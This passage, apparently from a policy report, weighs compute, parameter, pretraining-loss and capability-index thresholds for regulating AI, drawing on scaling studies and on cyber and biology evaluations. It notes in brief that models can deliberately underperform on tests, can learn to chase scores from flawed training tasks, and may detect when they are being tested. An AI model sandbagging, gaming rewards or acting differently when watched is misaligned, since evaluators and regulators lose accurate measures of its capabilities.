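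Both cases date from a time when reinforcement learning was a small part of training. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining, and expected it could soon make up most of the total. If reasoning training started at a tenth of pretraining compute, one tenfold increase would make the two about equal. Growth could not continue at that pace much longer, because reasoning training would already use about half of the total compute.

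If reinforcement learning made up a larger share of training compute, a big improvement in reasoning would add noticeably to the total that a threshold measures. But that total would combine two kinds of compute that improve capability by different amounts per operation, and nobody has established how to convert one into the other. The gain from reinforcement learning also depends on the strength of the base model and the quality of the reward signal, which may itself come from a separately trained model. Epoch AI nevertheless expects the developers that use the most compute to keep producing the most capable models, which would be enough for a threshold to work as a first filter.

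### Inference compute and tools

A model can become more capable after training ends by writing out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or by making many attempts and submitting the best one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes a common pattern in which accuracy rises by a roughly constant amount each time inference compute is multiplied by a given factor.

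Repeated attempts can help a lot when answers are easy to check. If a model solves a programming problem 5 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99 percent. An automatic test can then pick out the program that works. Extra attempts help much less without a reliable check, so the method suits mathematics and code better than fields like laboratory biology, where checking an answer may take an experiment.

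Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute can usually replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that using 100,000 to a million times the inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. On the first estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold, could perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, without further training.

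Cost limits the use of extra inference, because the user pays for it on every question, whereas a developer pays for training once. More attempts also help only if the model has some chance of finding the right answer. But a criminal or a government with one valuable target might well pay a high price for a single answer. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the extra inference, not just the developer.

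Tools have a similar effect and cost less. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's o3 scores much higher with tools than without them, and that Anthropic's Claude Code makes the underlying model much better at programming by connecting it to external tools and databases. Neither gain comes from more training compute. Web search also weakens the best argument for using parameter count as a trigger, because a small model that can look up an obscure fact does not need to store it.

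## Comparisons across released models

Released models include the large ones that legislators worry about, while the training experiments mostly used smaller models. Released models also differ in data, design, training method and date all at once, so comparing them shows how well compute or size predicts capability in practice, but not why. Most of these comparisons use general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

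### Compute and test scores

Erben and colleagues base part of their case for compute on 231 language models in a dataset collected by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. The models show a clear trend of lower loss with more training compute. Loss is the measure compute is most likely to predict, because pretraining minimises it.

Scores on particular tasks are harder to predict. In 2024 David Owen of Epoch AI studied eleven model architectures whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude, and tried to predict the scores of larger models from those of models trained with a tenth of the compute. The predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and by about 18 for individual tasks. Predicting one specific ability that worries a regulator is closer to predicting an individual task score than an average.

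Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto took a different approach in the same year, which they called observational scaling laws. They gathered the benchmark results of about 100 public models and found that three underlying factors accounted for nearly all the variation in scores. Within a single model family, such as the different sizes of Llama 2, capability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9). Families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into capability, so the fit is worse across families, which is the comparison a legal threshold requires.

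The largest comparison shows how much worse. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected MMLU-Pro scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated each model's training compute as 6ND and fitted the equation

log(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

where y is the score and C is training compute. The period term captures progress shared by the whole field, the developer term captures a company's own methods, and the remainder belongs to the individual model. By this equation, ten times the compute would raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent.

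Compute explained 32 percent of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45 percent among those from ten major developers. Much of the rest was specific to individual models. Even after allowing for the developer and the release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. If the less efficient model scored 50 percent, the other would score about 78 percent with the same compute.

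Compute seems to explain performance much better at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues compared the best models in their first and last periods, and attributed 77 percent of Llama 2 70B's score and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's to compute. This is the strongest statistical support for using compute to find the most advanced models, but it rests on two models and an uncertain estimate of GPT-4.5's compute. The paper estimates that GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula, so GPT-4.5 would have taken about 4 × 10^27, but OpenAI has not published a figure. The choice of MMLU-Pro also favours GPT-4.5, which falls below OpenAI's earlier o1 on a broader index of capability. Compute would probably explain a smaller share if o1 were the frontier model, because o1 used far less pretraining compute per point of capability.

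### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

From their 231 models, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (plausible range 5 to 14 months). Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress multiplied compute efficiency by 7.5 between their first and last periods. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so efficiency doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, a tenfold reduction in the compute needed takes a little under two years.

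Effective compute adjusts for this progress by multiplying a model's actual compute by an efficiency factor measured against a reference date. With early 2023 as the reference date, a typical model trained with 10^25 FLOP in late 2024 had an effective compute of 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler call effective compute a highly promising metric and recommend more research on it.

The factor is hard to choose. Over the same period, progress was 11-fold on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, and 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro. Companies differ even more. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek is 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft 60.5 times. Some of Microsoft's advantage may come from synthetic data, since the formula omits the compute of the models that generated it. A regulator could apply an average factor for the whole field, which would be badly wrong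 for many models, or calculate a separate factor for each model from its test results, in which case it would hardly need the compute figure.

Progress is fastest for small models. The least compute any major developer used to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score (15 percent, after adjusting for guessing) fell 50-fold in about two years. Mertens and colleagues found a fall of close to 8,000-fold when they included smaller developers. These figures track the most efficient model at each date, so they exaggerate what a typical developer could do, but they are still relevant to concerns about how quickly a capability spreads after it first appears.

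The densing law, which Xiao, Cai and colleagues proposed in 2024, describes the same trend for parameter count. They define a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model, trained in a standard way, would need to match its benchmark scores, divided by the number the model actually has. A model with 3 billion parameters that matches a 6-billion-parameter reference has a density of 2. Among open models, the highest density doubled about every three and a half months, or roughly elevenfold a year. A parameter threshold meant to catch a fixed level of capability would have to fall at the same rate.

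Part of that rise comes from training small models for longer rather than more efficiently. Density also depends on the skill tested, and Li's results on obscure facts suggest that the densing law describes reasoning and common benchmark skills better than factual memory.

### Hooker's and Ball's objections

Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker's conclusion that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a summary for policymakers, draws on the essay and argues that better data, post-training and architectures make compute an unstable proxy. Cohere contrasts compute thresholds with those for low birth weight or for obstacles near airports, where the measurement's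 link to harm is direct and well understood.

Llama 3 8B, Gemma 27B and one of Cohere's own models all beat the much larger Falcon 180B, and on a public leaderboard for open models, those with fewer than 13 billion parameters often matched or beat larger ones. Most of this is evidence against parameter count as a measure of capability, since the leaderboard compares models by size. But Falcon 180B is also a fair example against compute. Its developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, so by the formula it took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly five times as much as Llama 3 8B. However, all these models fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and results from mid-sized models are weak evidence on whether the best models need the most compute.

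Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the case for regulating companies instead of models, raised an economic objection in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. American banking law applies stricter rules to banks with more capital, which distorts incentives, but banks generally still want to grow. AI companies, however, want to reduce their spending on compute even without a legal threshold. Startups, universities and Chinese firms under export controls have little compute and must use it efficiently, while for the largest companies even a small efficiency gain can save millions of dollars.

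Ball concluded that regulators face two bad options. If they raise the threshold along with the frontier, the law covers only the largest companies, and smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities while staying below the threshold. If they keep the threshold fixed, the law eventually covers much of the industry. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates how many models fixed thresholds would capture. Its median projection is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Ball would drop compute as a trigger for regulating models but accept reporting requirements for the largest training runs.

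Defenders of the threshold concede much of this. Heim and Koessler claim only that compute works as an initial filter. They think it is misguided to debate whether capability thresholds are better, because a law can use both. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, adds that testing every new model for dangers would hurt startups most. The article acknowledges that small models sometimes beat large ones, but says the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

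Erben and colleagues similarly argue that developers have tended to spend efficiency gains on larger runs, so the compute used for notable models still grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. This answers Ball's point about costs, since a company that can get more from each operation has a reason to buy more of them. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability. To do this, they suggested in 2025 raising the EU's threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 would catch too many older models.

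The dispute therefore depends on whether a developer can build a frontier model without exceeding the threshold. Until December 2026, the public had little evidence about this, because the leading companies keep their training compute secret.

### Claude models below 10^26 operations

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company needs to train its models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took considerably less. These included some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure hurt Anthropic competitively but thought the issue was too important to keep secret.

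Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the finding on the same day in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan and McCandlish also led the 2020 scaling-laws paper that gave regulators the formula for training compute. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account in the Chinese technology press, summarises Kaplan's argument that algorithms have improved so fast that they now drive most of the growth in capability, and that total training compute reflects a model's capability much less well than its pretraining loss does. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on a single run. Compute would still be perhaps the most important resource in AI research, but developers would use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

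McCandlish gave no totals for individual models, which limits what anyone can conclude. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum discussion of the disclosure, reports a later clarification that the figures include post-training, so uncounted reinforcement learning does not explain why the models fell below the threshold. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, notes that "most" allows for exceptions, and guesses that Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26. If so, the threshold would have caught those models but missed some that were at the frontier at release.

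Even on this cautious reading, the disclosure is a serious problem for a fixed threshold of 10^26, because at least some models that advanced the frontier fell below it. California and New York use that threshold, and Erben and colleagues proposed it for the EU. The disclosure is much weaker evidence against the claim that the most capable models come from the largest runs. If rival companies also use less compute than outsiders assume, the Claude models could still rank near the top by compute, and a lower threshold would still cover them. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish expects that figure to cover more Claude models, which implies that at least some of them lie between 10^25 and 10^26.

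The disclosure covers only Anthropic. McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, but he has no access to their figures, which they treat as trade secrets. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's or Google's best models are also below 10^26, or whether Anthropic is an exception.

### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as a rival measure. OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5, and Pachocki suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on it. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. These limits would be voluntary, but a law could use loss in the same way.

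Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. OpenAI used its own code as the test text. GPT-4o's base model had a loss of 0.904, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 40 percent for the correct token. GPT-6.2 Astra's base model had a loss of 0.761, which corresponds to about 47 percent.

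Pachocki prefers loss because it summarizes broad ability in one number and does not reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks. It may also signal abilities that nobody has tested yet. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and unlike compute, it automatically reflects better data and algorithms.

OpenAI's pretraining loss has recently begun to fall much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the curve in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis by the evaluation organisation METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one. OpenAI did not publish the compute behind each point, so the curve cannot be used to separate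 the effect of larger runs from that of better methods. Raschka wished for a version of the chart with training compute on the horizontal axis.

### How a capability index works

To compare loss with what finished models can do, researchers need a single score for general capability. No single benchmark is enough, because strong models get nearly everything right on old benchmarks and weak models fail new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks using item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different tests.

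The method gives each model a capability c and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope s, and assumes that

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known results. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 130 should score 27 percent on it, a model at 140 should score 50 percent, and one at 150 should score 73 percent. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 100 and the same slope, the models at 130 and 150 would score 95 and 99 percent, so it would barely distinguish them. The online guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model doesn't have to be tested on every benchmark, because any overlapping set places it on the common scale. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

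The index ranks models fairly well when their scores are far apart. In Epoch AI's public data, OpenAI's o1 scores 142.7 and o3 scores 147.1, and their 90 percent ranges do not overlap. Rankings based on smaller gaps are less reliable, since each range is about three points wide.

Its intervals are harder to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the index to IQ. The gap between IQ scores of 115 and 130 need not represent the same increase in intelligence as the gap between 85 and 100, because the size of each step depends on the statistical model. The index also measures how well models tend to do on benchmarks, which partly influence what developers train their models on. A single score cannot show whether a model is unusually strong in one area, such as biology, and the index was not designed to measure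 danger.

The index also has more than one version. Anthropic adapted the method for its own use, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to *Epoch AI*, another page of the same guide, Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones because few benchmarks link the two sets of data. Globaia charts Claude Fable 5.2 at 179 on Anthropic's version and 174 on the public one, so a legal threshold of 175 would cover the model only on Anthropic's version. Epoch AI also refits the whole index as new results come in, which can move older scores by a few points. A statute would therefore have to specify a fixed version and a list of tests.

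### Loss compared with capability

Kaplan replied to Pachocki with a post that listed Anthropic's losses beside scores on its version of the index. 机器之心 reports the figures. The two companies measure loss on different texts, so losses in the upper part of the table cannot be compared with those in the lower part.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index (Anthropic's version) |
|---|---|---|
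| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
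| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. The difference comes mostly from reinforcement learning, which happens after the loss is measured. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's test would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher. Scores also rose by 10.5 points across the three Claude Sonnet models, with no change in loss.

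These cases come from 2024 and early 2025, when developers were first applying reinforcement learning on a large scale. Loss tracks capability much better among the seven most recent Anthropic models in the table. Loss and capability rank 20 of the 21 pairs of these models in the same order. The exception is the August internal model, which has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score. This suggests that loss can track capability well while post-training methods change only gradually. It doesn't show that loss is a reliable measure across companies, because all seven models come from one developer over about six months, when both its pretraining and its post-training were improving.

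The public index and OpenAI's loss also did not speed up together. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, about when reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's loss shows no such change until 2026. It accelerated sharply that year, but the index did not accelerate equally, as METR also found. Neither scale has natural units, so a sevenfold speed-up in loss cannot be converted into a speed-up in capability.

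Kaplan has two further objections to a limit on loss. First, developers could make their measured loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers never see it. Second, a limit on pretraining might lead developers to use smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this more dangerous because a flaw in one of thousands of training tasks can teach a model to chase scores. To support this, Kaplan reports that four recent Claude models misbehaved less in automated tests as their base models grew, with average misbehaviour scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was the most likely to detect that it was being tested.

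Anthropic instead proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding a capability index for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Outside evaluators would have access to unreleased models. Without that access, measures taken at release can miss more capable internal models. Anthropic's November internal model already scored nearly 7 points above the best publicly available Claude model.

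## Tests of dangerous capability

Government institutes and private evaluators test models for skills that could help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. These are the abilities that most worry legislators, and general benchmarks don't test them. Results from these specialized tests can be compared with a model's size and sometimes its compute.

### How the tests work

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced systems since late 2023. Its biology tests cover skills that a weapon-maker would share with ordinary researchers. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, one test has more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Biologists with PhDs score about 38 percent, and the best models have beaten that score by up to 60 percent. In another test, the model writes a protocol, or step-by-step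 instructions for a laboratory procedure. Other models grade the protocol out of ten, and a grade below five means it lacks something essential. AISI checked the grades by confirming in a laboratory that some of the protocols were feasible.

AISI also studies what people can do with a model's help. It had non-experts write protocols for recovering a virus, some using leading models and others using only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For instance, if 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, about 54 percent of the group with models would have. A feasible protocol is still far from a weapon, because someone has to carry it out.

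Cybersecurity tests are easier to score because an attack on a computer usually either works or fails. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model receives a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns points for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses.

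Cyber ranges test a whole attack instead of a single skill. AISI's "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The simulated network is easier to attack than a real one because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

On the other hand, test scores may understate what a model can do. Evaluators may not find the best way to use it, and some models can deliberately underperform. Scores also depend on the amount of inference compute. Lyptus Research measured the length of the cyber tasks a model could handle, based on how long they take a human. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when its token budget rose from two million to ten million.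 The model was the same in both tests, so its training compute, parameter count and effective complexity could not have predicted the difference.

### Cyber scores compared with size and compute

AISI's trends report does not name the models it tested, so nobody can compare its results with compute. The reports on named models compare them by release date. The table lists the sizes and CAISI cyber scores of three leading Chinese models, whose weights anyone can download. CTF-Archive is a collection of difficult hacking puzzles.

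| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | CTF-Archive | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | not given | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 32% | not given |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 39% | 21–24% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | secret | secret | 48% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | secret | secret | 71% | 41% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | secret | secret | 66% | 57% |

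The size given for GLM-5.2 is that of its predecessor, which the developer, Z.ai, describes in *GLM-5* (2026). Kimi K3's size comes from *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a study of model architectures. The ExploitBench range for GLM-5.2 comes from two separate reports.

DeepSeek V4 Pro appears to be the only one of the six whose training compute outsiders can calculate from the developer's own figures. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion training tokens, so the formula gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, 3 percent below the EU's threshold. Post-training may well have made up the difference, since DeepSeek trained a specialist model for each of several fields and then combined them.

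The other two open models are probably also below the American states' threshold of 10^26. With 104 billion active parameters, Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach it, nearly five times as many as V4 Pro used. A model of GLM-5's size would need more than 400 trillion. Only an enormous amount of post-training could put either model above the threshold. Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, according to the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it initial access.

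The best American models did much better, reaching 28.5 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 17 for Kimi K3 and 11 for GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, the most capable models used about 20 of the 41 flaws to run any code they chose, while Kimi K3 did so with none. Greater compute may be part of the reason. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that in one year Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined. But a company's total spending does not show how much compute went into any one model. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, so outsiders cannot assume that its best hacking models are above that threshold.

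A revenue test would not have covered GLM-5.2 either, though CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release. Its developer, Z.ai, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, about a fifth of California's threshold for a "large" developer.

Kimi K3 has the most parameters of the three open models and the best cyber results, but parameter count ranks the other two in the wrong order. GLM-5.2 did better than V4 Pro on the hacking puzzles and on AISI's cyber ranges, apparently with less than half the total parameters. The range results are useful confirmation because CAISI estimated V4 Pro's puzzle score from part of the test.

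General ability is also an imperfect guide to hacking ability. In an earlier CAISI evaluation, V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar scores in science and mathematics, including 90 and 91 percent on GPQA Diamond, but scored 32 and 46 percent on the hacking puzzles. Even within cybersecurity, GPT-5.5 scores higher than Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive but lower on ExploitBench. No single number for each model, whether based on compute, loss or a capability index, could reproduce both rankings.

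Distillation could produce this kind of uneven profile. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* links the model's weak exploit scores to an allegation by the US science adviser Michael Kratsios that its developer, Moonshot AI, distilled an Anthropic model. This explanation remains a hypothesis, but if it is correct, Kimi K3's own training compute is even less informative about where its abilities came from.

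### Biological models

Specialised biological models learn from protein or DNA sequences and can be useful with far less compute than a chatbot. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) estimate that training AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10^20 FLOP. That is a thousandth of the 10^23 FLOP at which models start to count as general-purpose under the EU's guidelines. They warn that a model predicting how viral proteins interact with a host could also significantly help a weapon-maker with little compute.

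ESM3, a model for designing proteins, is larger. It comes in versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, and anyone can download the smallest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) gives its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly ten times the 10^23 threshold. The paper attributes this figure to the smallest version, but it fits the largest much better. By the formula, the largest would reach that total in a little over two passes through the reported 771 billion tokens, while the smallest would need about 165. So it is likely that the downloadable version took less than 10^23 FLOP to train and that the largest, which users can reach only through the company's filtered service, took more.

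The revoked American order set its threshold for biological models at 10^23 operations, which would have covered the large ESM3 but not AlphaFold, and probably not the small ESM3. In the EU, ESM3 fails the guidelines' test for type of output regardless of its compute, because it produces protein sequences and structures. Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the inputs that can count towards a designation of systemic risk, but only general-purpose models can be designated. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. They note that even the smallest version exceeds the billion-parameter mark in the Act's preamble, so this is a rare case in which parameter count could support wider coverage than compute.

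It is still uncertain how dangerous ESM3 is. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that the model could make four of them easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. They based this on plausibility, not an experiment, and they cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk. AISI's published results don't settle the question because they mainly concern language models. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, developers and policymakers have not yet agreed which capabilities of biological AI create the greatest risk, so a trigger based on tests would also have problems.

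The review also describes a precaution that most of the proposed measures would not reflect. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses known to infect humans. Replacing those sequences with the same amount of harmless DNA would leave the compute and parameter count unchanged but make the model less useful for designing a human virus. Further training might restore that ability, and it would add little to the total compute if the dataset were small enough.

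An effective-complexity measure might detect the difference if the regulator calculated it on sequences from human viruses. The studies of effective complexity described earlier provide no evidence on this because none included a test of biological or hacking ability. Researchers could start with the three Chinese models, whose weights are public, but three models are too few to establish a correlation.

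### How far open models trail

Anyone can run an open-weight model, so the time these models take to match the best closed ones indicates how quickly a dangerous capability becomes widely available. The most recent estimate of this lag for hacking, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026, is six to seven months. It is based on GLM-5.3, then the top open model on Epoch's cyber index. AISI reached a similar figure in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

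| Evaluator | Open models | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 |
| Lyptus Research | Several, early 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| Epoch AI | Best since January 2026 | General | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |

The estimates depend on the tests. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, but on the cyber ranges it matched one released almost seven months earlier. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched models that were two months old, while CAISI, whose evaluation included non-public tests, found that it matched one that was eight months old.

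These open models are also large. Kimi K3 has seven times as many parameters as Llama 3 405B, and few people own the hardware to run it. The lag therefore shows how soon a well-equipped group could run a capable model without the developer's supervision. It would presumably take longer before a model with the same ability could run on a laptop.

Models that stay the same distance behind the leaders can still become more dangerous. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a test of long cyberattacks. Closed models first solved some of its tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3, though still behind the leaders, had solved some by that summer.

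### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues explain why capabilities spread in this way, and why the largest developers can stay ahead all the same. They describe a model's performance p as a function of the money i spent on training compute:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h converts money into operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function f_a converts operations into performance and improves as algorithms get better. Together, these improvements cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

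Better efficiency makes a given level of performance cost less, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). It also lets a given budget buy more performance, so the developers with the largest budgets reach new levels first (the performance effect). Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations, which only the largest developer can afford, and a smaller firm can afford 10^25. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, the smaller firm can build a model with that capability. The largest developer, still using 10^26 operations, can build a model that would previously have taken 10^27.

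A threshold of 10^26 would still cover the second model, where any new danger is most likely to appear. It would no longer cover the smaller firm's model, even though legislators already know that its capability is dangerous. The argument therefore supports using compute thresholds to find new dangers but not to contain known ones.

As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford 10^26 operations, and a law with its threshold at that level covers each of them. But better algorithms let developers reach the same capability without crossing the threshold. To keep covering that capability, legislators would have to lower the threshold about tenfold every two years, at the rates of progress estimated earlier, and the law would soon apply to universities and small companies. Even a lower threshold would not help once someone had published or stolen a model's weights, because other people could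 then use the model without training anything.

The results from 2026 broadly fit the theory. In April, two closed models from very large spenders, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen benchmarks and also found a major advance in building exploits. Open models were catching up with the closed models of the previous winter.

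Pilz and colleagues acknowledge several exceptions. If performance reaches a ceiling, as it did long ago in reading handwritten digits, smaller developers can catch up completely. Some dangers may appear first in cheap specialised models, such as those in biology. A developer may also fail to notice a dangerous capability until after release, in which case it helps little that the law covered that developer first.

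Anthropic's disclosure, which was not available when the 2023 paper was written, raises a further difficulty. A legal threshold applies to the compute used for one model, but the biggest spenders on compute may use most of it for other things, such as experiments. The argument may therefore be a better reason to watch the biggest spenders than to watch the biggest training runs.

Pilz and colleagues recommend using the time between a danger's first appearance and its spread to prepare defences. The largest developers could, for example, use their better models to find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This may not work in biology, where even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed by a weaker one.

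### From capability to harm

Two models with the same test score can pose very different risks, often for reasons unrelated to compute, size or complexity. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor users, block dangerous requests and ban offenders. Publishing the weights permanently removes these options without changing the model.

Safeguards vary just as widely. AISI found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards against certain malicious requests as they had needed for a model released six months earlier, though it eventually found weaknesses in every system it tested. GLM-5.2 never refused to continue in ten exploit-building tasks, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models that CAISI tested. CAISI had turned off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their hacking ability, so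 their hacking scores come from versions more dangerous than those the public can use.

Price affects how many attacks someone can attempt. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long run on a cyber range costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, although each would probably get less far. A low active parameter count can make misuse cheaper, and a law that treated a low count as a sign of safety would not account for this.

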